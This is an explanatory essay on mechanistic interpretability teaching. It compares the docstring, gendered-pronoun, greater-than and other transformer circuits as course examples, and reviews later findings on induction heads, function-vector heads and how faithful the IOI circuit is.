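In its 2022 request for new tasks, Redwood listed docstrings among those it was less keen on. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, found the docstring task by searching code for text that a four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer one. The idea came from Nanda's list of open problems. Nanda had trained both models, which were small and had no MLP layers, on about 22 billion tokens, roughly 4 billion of them Python code.

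In one common style of docstring, each line begins with ":param" and the name of an argument, in the order the function lists them. Conmy and colleagues give an example in which a function takes the arguments "files, obj, state, size, shape, option". Its docstring has already described "state" and "size", so the word after the next ":param" should be "shape".

On simpler versions of the task, the model was right about 75% of the time, but it could get the answer by finding the argument that follows the last one described, by counting the lines, or by discarding the names that had already appeared twice. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model did at least the first two. They added extra arguments so that only the first method would work. In the example, counting lines would give the third argument, "state", and discarding the repeated names would leave "files", "obj", "shape"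 and "option", with no way to pick out "shape".

The model succeeded on 56% of these harder prompts, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers subtracted the logit of the highest-scoring wrong argument from that of the right one, and the average difference was only 0.5. This test is stricter than the one for IOI because it compares the right answer with the highest-scoring of several wrong answers.

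The researchers used activation patching with three kinds of altered prompt. One replaced the correct argument in the function's definition, another replaced the other arguments there, and the third replaced the names in the docstring. Each change removed a different piece of information, so they could trace each piece through the model separately.

1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size". Head 2.0 then attends from "shape" to that comma. The position of "shape" now carries the information that "size" came before it.
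2. At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head. The previous "param" was followed by "size", so the head attends to "size" in the docstring and copies information about it to the final position.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use "size" to find the position with the matching information, which is that of "shape". They copy "shape" to the output.

The chain extends the induction circuit. In ordinary induction, a single previous-token head labels a token with the one before it. Here a comma separates the two arguments, so the labelling takes two steps. The current token is "param", so another head must first fetch "size", the word to match. Heimersheim and Janiak named heads 3.0 and 3.6 argument movers because they resemble IOI's name movers. These heads gave the right argument only about twice as much attention as the other arguments, which fits with the model's low confidence.

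### How the model finds the latest line

Step 2 doesn't fully explain how head 1.4 behaves. The docstring contains two earlier lines, so "param" is followed once by "state" and once by "size". Head 1.4 attends much more to the more recent of the two, whereas a plain induction head should attend equally to both.

Heimersheim and Janiak found almost no change when they swapped the numbers that encode each token's position between the two argument names, which suggests that the model relies little on these numbers here. They then looked at head 0.4, which gives nearly the same raw score to every position it can see. Because a head can only look backwards, it divides its attention among more positions later in the text. If the scores are exactly equal, each position receives a weight of 1/*n* at the *n*th token, which is 0.10 at the tenth token and 0.025 at the fortieth. The size of the weight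 therefore indicates how far into the text the token is.

Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns between the two names reversed head 1.4's preference. This is good causal evidence that the model gets the order of the lines from head 0.4. It also shows that positional information can come from the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

Head 1.4 was also odd because it attends to a recent token in step 1 and acts as an induction head in step 2. The researchers tested it on short sequences of random words in which one token appeared both near the start and at the end. When that token was "param", the head attended to the word after its first occurrence, as an induction head would. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With ordinary words such as "lemon", the head attended only to the marker at the start of the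 text and was apparently inactive. Later work on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data found many more patterns in this head than these two.

### How much of the task the docstring circuit explains

Heimersheim and Janiak settled on eight heads, adding four from the first two layers (0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2) to the four in the main chain. Head 0.2 is probably the previous-token head that the induction step needs, though they were less confident about it. Patching could not reveal heads 0.2 and 0.4 because the altered prompts left the word "param" and the order of the lines unchanged, so the researchers added both by hand.

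Heads 0.5 and 1.2 have supporting roles. Head 0.5 mostly transforms the token at its own position, although it initially looked like a duplicate token head. Forcing it to attend only to the current token reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1, whereas patching its output could reduce it by up to 1.1. Head 1.2 slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, which makes the model less likely to repeat "size".

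With all other heads patched, the eight heads predicted the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. That is three quarters of the full model's success rate, or 64% of its advantage over guessing. The researchers more cautiously said the circuit recovered "up to half" of the model's performance. Adding head 1.0 raised the success rate to 48%, and also adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's.

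A matching success rate is weak evidence for a circuit because the full model also contains heads that hurt its performance on this task. Removing two of them, heads 0.0 and 2.2, raised the model's success rate to 72%. A circuit that leaves out useful heads can therefore still match the model's score if it also leaves out harmful ones.

Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, later tested the docstring circuit more strictly. In their experiments, the average logit difference between the right argument and the best wrong one was 0.48 for the full model and −0.62 for the eight heads, so the heads favored the wrong argument on average. This is compatible with a success rate of 42%, because the circuit can still favor the right argument on a large minority of prompts. When they kept only the 37 connections that the original explanation treats as important, the score fell to −1.6. Heimersheim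 and Janiak hadn't been able to test individual connections because they lacked the software.

ACDC found a circuit with 258 connections that scored 0.58 and matched the full model's predictions more closely. With a stricter setting, it found a circuit with 34 connections, similar to the manual one, that did about as badly (−1.7). It recovered heads 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, so the main chain appears to be right. But the small circuit that is easy to explain loses much of the behaviour, and the circuit that performs well has seven times as many connections.

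Heimersheim and Janiak didn't know how head 1.4 switches between its roles, what the harmful head 2.2 is for, or why the model appears to run more than one method at once. It was also unclear why only the four-layer model could do the task, since the chain seems to need just three layers of heads acting on one another's output. In the discussion below their post, they called this a coincidence, and Nanda thought the three-layer model might have lacked data or capacity. Three-layer models with MLP layers turned out to be able to do the task.

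### A preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns

In the docstring task, the model can find everything it needs in the prompt, and in the greater-than task, it can start from a number in the prompt. Choosing a pronoun to follow "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" depends on an association between "Dave" and "he" that the prompt doesn't contain.

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer (2023) submitted *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* less than two hours before the hackathon's deadline. It ranked first among the mechanistic interpretability entries and second in the judges' overall choice. They call the circuit preliminary, which is fair for a weekend's work.

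The gendered-pronoun task closely matches a B-graded problem on Nanda's list, which was to find out how a model chooses pronouns. Nanda suggested using a rhetorical question such as "Lina is a great friend, isn't", because the rest of the sentence doesn't give away the answer, and credited the idea to Marius Hobbhahn. Mathwin and Corlouer's prompts have almost exactly this form.

They used an early version of ACDC, which starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on each connection with one from a comparison prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the replacement increases this divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out of the circuit, so a higher threshold produces a smaller circuit.

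Conmy and colleagues give the fullest description of the result. They ran ACDC on 100 of the team's sentences with a threshold of 0.05, treating the name, "is", "person", "isn" and "'t" as separate positions and grouping the rest. In their account, information about gender reaches the answer in three steps.

1. At the name, head 0.4 and the first MLP layer process the token, and further MLP layers, especially 3 and 5, add to the result.
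2. At the word "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring the information forward. MLP 7 then processes it.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and help produce the pronoun. MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output.

The model first gathers information about gender at "is", which is surprising because the word has nothing to do with gender. A head at the end of the sentence could attend directly to "Dave", much as IOI's name movers attend to "Mary". MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming connections than any other part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues saw this use of an intermediate word as early evidence that language models collect a summary of earlier text at certain tokens. MLP layers also matter more here than in IOI, as one might expect if the model has to look up an association with the name.

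Mathwin and his co-authors also confirmed that the heads attend to the expected words when the model runs normally, and used path patching to test the route through "is". These checks are useful because Conmy and colleagues' description relies on the same sentences and search method, so it isn't an independent replication. Conmy and colleagues also presented their description as qualitative evidence and didn't report how much of the model's performance the circuit keeps, so readers can't compare it directly with the 89% for greater-than.

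### Objections to the pronoun circuit

The most important criticism concerned the comparison prompts, in which the team had replaced the name with "That person", as in "That person is a really great friend, isn't". This removes the name itself as well as its gender, so the search will pick up components that recognise a name or prepare the model to output a pronoun, even if they have no role in choosing between "he" and "she".

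One of the hackathon's judges, whose demonstration notebook the team had used, would have chosen a name of the opposite gender as the baseline. If "Sarah" replaces "Dave", both sentences contain a name and call for a pronoun, and mainly the gender changes. The comparison sentences for greater-than follow the same principle by replacing one year, 1741, with another, 1701. The judge guessed that a significant part of the pronoun circuit detects the name and attends to it, with some extra work to look up its gender. An opposite-gender baseline would test that directly.

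The same judge thought the team had made the circuit look more selective than it was. The entry reported that the circuit used 5% of all combinations of a head and a token position, but most words in the sentence probably don't matter for the pronoun. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a ten-token sentence gives 1,440 combinations. If only three positions matter, position alone rules out 70% of the combinations, regardless of which heads matter. The judge valued the team's discussion of how much the circuit depended on the threshold, which is a limitation of any result from this method.

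Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), a group that included Hanna, later looked for the components of GPT-2 small responsible for gender bias. They used three methods, including automated circuit discovery, which identified largely the same components. This makes it more plausible that gender information has a stable location in the model, but bias is broader than picking a pronoun for a name, so the result doesn't confirm the route through "is". It also remains unexplained how the MLP layers at the name turn "Dave" into information about gender.

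## What a course gains and loses by starting from another circuit

Any of the three circuits just described could replace induction heads or IOI in a course, but each would require extra work from the teacher. The table compares all five circuits.

| | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | two layers, no MLP layers (larger models have them too) | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | four layers, no MLP layers | GPT-2 small |
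| Components | at least 2 heads | 26 heads | 7 or 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 8 heads | about 5 heads and 6 MLP layers, no settled count |
| Role of MLP layers | none | needed but unexplained | make the comparison | none | probably look up the name's gender |
| Kind of answer | one token | one token, two candidates | a range of numbers | one token, several candidates | one token, two candidates |
| Ready notebook | yes, with exercises | yes, with exercises | research code in a different library | research notebook | hackathon code |
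| Compute | very little | free online notebook | similar to IOI | less than IOI | similar to IOI, plus an automatic search |
| Later study | extensive | extensive | moderate | little | little on this circuit, more on gender bias |
| Practical interest | in-context learning | low | whether models calculate or memorise | code completion | gender bias |

The published explanations of the induction, IOI and docstring circuits involve only attention heads, and these three circuits also have the most usable notebooks. A course built from ready-to-use examples will therefore tend to leave out MLP layers.

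### Greater-than as a lesson on MLP layers

With the greater-than circuit, students see attention heads pass along a start year and MLP layers turn it into a preference for later years. They also have to replace the logit difference between two answers with another measure, because dozens of answers are right. Choosing a measure is a large part of research, and IOI gives little practice in it.

One part of the lesson can be done on paper. Because the input changes only the strength of a neuron's fixed pattern, one neuron can favour only the pattern's highest point or, if the strength is negative, its lowest. Two patterns together can do better. Suppose one neuron has the pattern *y* with strength 2(YY + 10), where YY is the last two digits of the start year, and another has the pattern −*y*² with strength 1. The total score for an answer *y* is

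2(YY + 10)·*y* − *y*² = (YY + 10)² − (*y* − (YY + 10))²

The score is highest at *y* = YY + 10, so the model's top answer is 42 for 1732 and 51 for 1741. Scores fall equally on both sides of the peak, so producing a sharp cutoff at the start year requires more neurons. GPT-2's real neurons are less regular.

Students can predict which prompts will make the real model use the circuit, then check. Hanna and colleagues tried a falling sequence, "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16". GPT-2 small spread its probability roughly evenly on both sides of YY and used different heads and MLP layers. The reversed sentences about wars make a good contrast because the model uses the circuit on them by mistake. Students can also compare the circuit with others of similar size and position. In the original experiments, those other circuits did very badly if they cut every path from the start year through the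 heads and MLP layers to the output.

The teacher's main job would be to rewrite the experiments in TransformerLens, because the published code uses a library called rust-circuit. The search for components used only 490 sentences, so it shouldn't need special hardware. The paper's appendix on applying the method to other problems would help the teacher write the instructions.

### Docstrings as a small model to study in full

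The docstring model has only 32 attention heads and no MLP layers, so students can patch every head at every important position and follow a chain of several attention steps from start to finish. Heimersheim and Janiak used just 50 prompts for their patching experiments and published a notebook with interactive plots.

In the discussion below the docstring post, one of its researchers explained why the direction of patching matters. Suppose the model answers correctly only if heads X and Y both carry the right information. Restoring X alone in a run on an altered prompt doesn't help, because Y is still wrong, but breaking X in a normal run ruins the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one fixes the answer and breaking one does no harm. IOI's backup heads are a similar case, since breaking the name movers has surprisingly little effect. Nanda's tutorials usually begin by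 restoring activations, whereas the docstring researcher teaches breaking them first and recommends checking both directions.

Students could also repeat one of the researchers' mistakes. The researchers once replaced "param" with "arg" in the altered prompts because they thought the words were equivalent, but a head in the first layer treats "param" specially, so the replacement changed more than they intended.

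A teacher would have to turn the notebook into exercises and decide what counts as success. Even the full model is right only slightly more than half the time, and the circuit does worse. Studying it would be a good lesson in evaluating circuits but a discouraging first lesson. Students would also learn much the same things from the docstring circuit as from IOI, so it makes more sense as a smaller replacement for IOI than as an addition.

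### Pronouns as a way into bias

The pronoun task fits IOI's notebook better than the other two. It has one right answer and one natural wrong answer, so students can measure the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" and keep most of the code. They could first run the hackathon's comparison of "Dave" with "That person", then the opposite-gender comparison a judge recommended, and see which components stop mattering.

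Students have no reliable answer to check their work against. The hackathon team reported that its circuit kept 65% of the full model's performance, but its comparison prompts make that figure hard to interpret. The teacher would need to run a better comparison first or present the exercise as an open question.

The next step could be to ask whether a model separates facts about gender from stereotypes. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) studied this in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The woman is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". "She" is the expected continuation of both, but it follows from the meaning of the noun only in the first. They used an automatic method to find the smallest circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each kind of prompt.

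The circuits for gender bias and factual gender overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on prompts like "The nurse identifies as" fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts like "She identifies as". Ablating the neurons most relevant to gender bias also sharply reduced the models' ability to get factual gender right, and some bias benchmarks did not reveal this damage. Students would learn from this example why it is risky to remove a bias by deleting its circuit.

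Veloso and Schütze also found that circuits from prompts with names worked worst on the other kinds of prompt. An exercise based only on "Dave" might therefore teach students little about how the model handles gender in general. A better version would include words like "sister" and "nurse", though GPT-2 small may not behave like models more than 50 times its size.

### Other circuits a course could use

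ARENA already has exercises on four of the six further candidates, namely balanced brackets, modular addition, function vectors and attribution graphs. It has none on the other two, acronyms and entity tracking, or on greater-than, docstrings or pronouns.

Acronyms would give students practice with answers longer than one token. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses made-up names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which GPT-2 small should continue with "WVZ". Four "letter mover" heads attend from the current position to the capital letter of the next word in the name and copy it. The letters already written help them find the right word.

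On the acronym task, the correct letter's logit was on average 2.22 higher than that of the most likely wrong letter, so the correct letter was about nine times as likely. Ablating every component outside the circuit slightly improved this performance. MLP layers didn't matter for the task, so a course that teaches acronyms instead of IOI still won't show students what MLPs contribute.

Five of the eight acronym heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) are also in the IOI circuit, so students who have studied IOI could ask whether these heads do the same job in both tasks. Head 9.9, for example, copies names in IOI and letters in the acronym task. The code uses TransformerLens, but the researchers ran it on a 40-gigabyte data-centre GPU and still had to limit themselves to 800 prompts, so a teacher would want a smaller set. Building the prompts also takes care, because only 381 of 6,775 common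 nouns split into tokens in the required way.

The circuits for balanced brackets and modular addition come from small models, each trained on a single task. A string of brackets is balanced if the number of opening brackets minus closing ones never drops below zero, reading from left to right, and ends at zero. Students can work out this rule in advance and look for each part of it in the model. For instance, a head that attends evenly to all positions can compute the share of brackets that are opening ones.

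In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. To add *a* and *b* modulo 113, the model gives each possible answer *c* a score close to

sum over a few frequencies *w* of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where each *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1. At wrong answers, they partly cancel out. The model gets there using the same rule for rotations as the pointer-arithmetic exercise on induction heads:

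cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

Modular addition gives MLP layers a clear role and has an almost complete mathematical explanation. Students can also see the model first memorise its examples during training and later learn the general rule. But the model learns only this task, so the exercise can't show students how to isolate one behaviour in a model that has thousands.

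Entity tracking is closer to what people need from a language model. The prompt says which box each of several objects is in, such as an apple in box C, then begins a sentence about what box C contains. The model has to complete it with "apple". Haklay and colleagues list a circuit of 64 heads in four groups for this task in LLaMA-7B. They also found that several heads labelled as fetching the right object don't do so consistently. A teacher would need a larger GPU or remote access to a model, and have to warn students that their results might disagree with the published labels.

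Students learn to change what a model does by using function vectors. They extract a vector from examples, such as pairs of opposites, and add it to the model's activations on a new prompt. The ARENA exercises also introduce nnsight, a library that works with larger models. But a function vector doesn't explain each step of the computation, so the exercise supplements a lesson on circuits rather than replacing it.

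Attribution graphs come closest to current research. In a well-known example from Anthropic, a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A student can see an intermediate step that never appears in the text and test whether the answer depends on it. The main drawback is that each graph describes one prompt and relies on a substitute for the MLP layers that only approximates the originals.

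### Whether the usual pair should stay

The best argument for keeping induction heads and IOI is that researchers share a vocabulary based on them. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists both among its few examples of well-understood circuits. The terms "argument movers" and "letter movers" echo IOI's "name movers", so a newcomer who knows the original term can guess what the new ones mean. The methods also carry over to other circuits. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) looked for the components that make GPT-2 small continue "Alice" with "walks" but "Alice and Bob" with "walk". A small share of the model was enough for the basic task, but more complex sentences needed substantially more of it.

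But students could learn this vocabulary from a lecture and a short demonstration, without spending two days on IOI. The vocabulary also lacks terms for what the MLP layers do in greater-than, and familiar labels can be misleading. Haklay and colleagues tested a head in another small model that earlier research had called a previous-token head, and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

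A more practical reason to keep the pair is that its exercises have already been tested. In ARENA's eighth round, participants' average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. These are self-ratings from a week that covered many topics, so they don't show that IOI works better than another circuit would. But they suggest that the current course works, and a teacher with little time has good reason not to replace it with untested notebooks.

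IOI also has many follow-up papers, so students can compare their results with later findings, which helps most after they have finished the basics. A drawback of using a famous circuit is that students can find the answers without doing the experiments. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent using Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six published circuit-analysis tasks. They found evidence that the model had memorised at least one and could guess others from superficial clues. A student who asks an AI assistant about a famous circuit may get a correct explanation that isn't based on the experiments in the notebook.

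The IOI circuit contains the induction circuit, which is a strong reason to teach induction first but a weaker reason to teach IOI second. Students could instead build on induction by studying the docstring circuit, which also contains an induction step, or the greater-than circuit, which uses heads 5.5 and 6.9, both induction heads in IOI.

Students don't learn how an MLP layer works from either induction heads or the indirect object identification circuit. This is a convincing reason to add an example that covers MLP layers, but not to drop induction heads, because beginners need to understand how heads pass information to one another before they can see what the MLP layers receive.

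The objection that IOI lacks practical relevance is weaker. IOI is not an important behaviour in itself, but the research on gender suggests that more important behaviours have messier circuits. Beginners benefit from one clean case, but they should study a messy one soon afterwards so that they don't assume clean circuits are normal.

A course that teaches only solved problems also leaves out the experience of not knowing the answer. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are an easy way to add it. Most months, the lab releases a small trained model with a starter notebook and asks people to work out the model's algorithm. One model counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and another finds the largest number. The ARENA challenges that inspired the series work in a similar way. These are still toy models, but students can't finish the exercise by reproducing a bar chart from a paper.

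A course could also keep the IOI task but use a much smaller model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports perfect accuracy from a one-layer model with two heads, trained only on IOI. Such a model would be quick to train and easy to inspect in full, but it works differently from GPT-2's circuit, which needs several layers of heads. Teaching both would show students that two models can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. A course that taught only the small model would lose the best reason to teach IOI, which is that the behaviour comes from a model trained on general text.

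On balance, induction heads should stay first in the course, because nearly everything else builds on them. IOI is easier to shorten or replace. A short version could cover the logit difference, activation patching and backup heads, and leave harder kinds of path patching to students who plan to use them.

### Three examples that would fill the gaps

After induction heads and a short version of IOI, three more examples would cover most of what the usual pair leaves out. The times are rough estimates, in line with the one or two days that each of ARENA's newer sets takes.

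1. **Greater-than, one day.** Students choose a measure for a range of answers, trace the start year to the MLP layers and combine a few neurons. They then predict which new prompts will use the circuit.
2. **Gendered pronouns, one day.** Students compare two sets of altered prompts and decide which components really depend on gender. They repeat the test with words like "sister" and "nurse", then check whether ablating a component affects both.
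3. **An attribution graph of a two-step question, one to two days.** Students build or load a graph for a question like the one about Dallas. They replace the intermediate feature and see whether the answer changes as expected.

Greater-than should come before attribution graphs so that students can return to a task they know when they learn the new method. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a good example to follow. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, which are networks that imitate the MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. It tested them on greater-than because researchers already had a detailed account of that circuit.

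The full sequence takes three to four days. That fits in a term-long course, but not in a bootcamp with one week for all of interpretability, where some participants already get through only half the material. Such a bootcamp could replace the later IOI exercises with exercises on greater-than and use its existing exercises on attribution graphs. The pronoun exercise could become a final project, where the lack of a settled answer is an advantage.

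## What later research changed in the standard account

Later experiments weakened the claims that induction heads drive in-context learning and that GPT-2 small solves indirect object identification (IOI) by discarding the repeated name. A student who has done the standard exercises will probably believe both. The claims about individual heads have held up better. Most of these heads do roughly what the original papers described, and researchers have found the same kinds in other models.

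### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and the model has to solve a new one. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model should answer "dry". An ordinary induction head can't supply that answer because "dry" isn't in the prompt.

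Function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task, are a better candidate than induction heads for explaining in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They gave every head an induction score and a function vector (FV) score. The induction score came from the usual test with repeated random tokens. For the FV score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average on correct examples of the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the top FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. Removing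 the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that contribute to the model's function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads by ablating heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it sharply. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap grew with model size.

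The result was reversed on the 2022 measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original claim therefore fits what Olsson and colleagues measured better than it fits few-shot learning.

That quantity can also mislead, because it can improve when the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a gap of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.4 and 2.8, the model is worse at both positions, but the gap has grown to 0.6. The researchers' explanation was that the model can predict some tokens from either general language statistics or the context, so when an ablation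 damages the first ability, the context reduces the loss by more.

The same division appears in newer designs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses some of its layers. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But in the two nonstandard models, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting later tokens in a passage. Both models relied on induction more than the standard model did.

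Induction heads still matter for plain copying, but other components matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and, in a separate test, the MLP layer beside it. Removing the MLP layer had an equal or larger effect. In the smallest model, a copying score changed by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP layer. This doesn't show that MLPs do the copying, because an entire MLP layer is a much larger part of a model than one head. But it does mean that a large effect from ablating an induction head isn't evidence that attention does all the copying.

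A full account of few-shot learning will probably involve many more heads than a two-head circuit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. An expanded set of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, with a margin of 0.89 against 0.55 on one kind of label.

Induction heads may still be important as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, which have published training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, but no head shifted from FV to induction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

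Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the better FV mechanism. Alternatively, these heads might do both jobs, and their induction scores might fall only because they divide their attention. The finding that FV heads with low induction scores matter a great deal counts against this second explanation. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form, but Yin and Steinhardt left that to future work.

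### Copying words instead of tokens

The textbook induction head copies one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they called concept induction heads, that copy a whole word at once. Suppose "waxwing" appears twice in a text and the tokenizer splits it into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model reaches "w" in the second occurrence, an ordinary induction head attends to "ax" in the first. A concept induction head attends to the end of the first occurrence, where models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word.

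To find such heads, the researchers made prompts in which random tokens and a real word appeared twice. They took each head's output from just before the word's second appearance and patched it into a prompt that lacked the first copy. If the word begins with the tokens "w" and "ax", a head that carries only the next token should make "w" more likely, but a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. Across four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the tests for these two effects picked out mostly different heads.

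Ablation further separated concept heads from ordinary induction heads. Removing concept heads from Llama 2 7B made it worse at translating and at naming synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the ordinary induction heads made it fail at copying nonsense, but it could still translate. It could copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough for that task. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, models asked to repeat a passage tended to paraphrase it. Llama 3 8B, for example, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

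Concept heads seem to carry meanings that don't depend on the language. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs while Llama 2 was translating a word from Spanish to Italian. They then patched those outputs into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese to Chinese, and the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they patched the outputs of function vector (FV) heads instead, the output language changed and the meaning stayed the same.

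The separation is imperfect because some heads do both kinds of copying, and removing ordinary induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B. But the finding shows a limit of the standard classroom test. Random tokens don't form words, so a student who uses them to look for induction heads will find the ones that copy tokens but may miss the ones that copy meanings.

### How an induction head forms

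Introductory accounts usually say induction heads appear suddenly because a previous-token head and an induction head are each useless without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in two-layer models without MLP layers. Each prompt contained two images, each followed by its label, and then one of the images again. The model had to predict the repeated image's label from the context, because the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt.

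The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50% accuracy, and then jumped to almost 100%. By then, several of the eight second-layer heads were strong induction heads. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together could do about as well. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Several previous-token heads fed several induction heads, so the usual diagram of one previous-token head feeding one induction head is a simplification even for a very small model.

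Singh and colleagues then fixed parts of the computation in their finished form from the start of training and watched how quickly the rest developed. They concluded that three parts have to develop together:

- attending to the previous token and passing it on
- matching the current token with that information
- copying the right label to the output

If only one part was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. A simple model shows why several parts together produce a sudden drop. Suppose three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* must multiply to a target *t*, and the loss is ½(*t* − *abc*)². Training changes *a* at a rate proportional to

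(*t* − *abc*) · *bc*

If *b* and *c* are still close to zero, *a* improves very slowly, and the same is true for the other two numbers. Progress stays slow until all three have grown a little, and then speeds up. If *b* and *c* already have their final values, *a* improves steadily from the start.

Most earlier explanations emphasised the first two parts and treated copying as easy. In these experiments, adding more image classes slowed matching and adding more labels slowed copying, and either could delay the jump. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to copy, so copying might also affect when its jump happens, but a task with a handful of labels can't show whether it does.

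### Stricter tests of the IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI researchers, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood developed partly in response to the IOI project. In the original test, the circuit had retained 87% of the full model's average logit difference. Variengien let the MLP layers act normally on every path but allowed only the circuit's own heads to pass on the relevant information. The average logit difference was then 1.854, about half of the full model's. It was 0.831, or 22% of the full model's, in a stricter version that preserved only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit.

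The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.127 in both versions. If they follow a normal distribution, the scrubbed model ranked the wrong name above the right one about a fifth of the time in the first version and about a third of the time in the second. So the circuit, as the paper describes it, leaves out information that GPT-2 small uses. Some of that information probably passes through the MLP layers, which the paper didn't study.

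One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to a different part of the evidence, the use of averages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 3 and 4, while the circuit's are 6 and 1. Both average 3.5, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful, but it is off by 3 on each sentence. The IOI circuit does much worse when researchers instead average the size of the error on each sentence. Averages are reasonable for explaining why the model usually succeeds, but they are little help in explaining why it fails on a particular sentence.

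Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score also depends on details that many readers would skip over:

- Cutting individual connections between components, instead of removing whole heads, raised the score. When they did this only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from one three-name sentence, instead of an average over many, lowered it.
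- Ablating heads at every position, including positions where the circuit uses them, lowered it.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention it second.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher score than comparing the two averages.

Even with one fixed method, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen because the score divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the full model's difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

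There isn't always a correct ablation method. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny transformer built to compute what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that information with its value from another text changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text. Replacing it with zero breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the second test but not the first.

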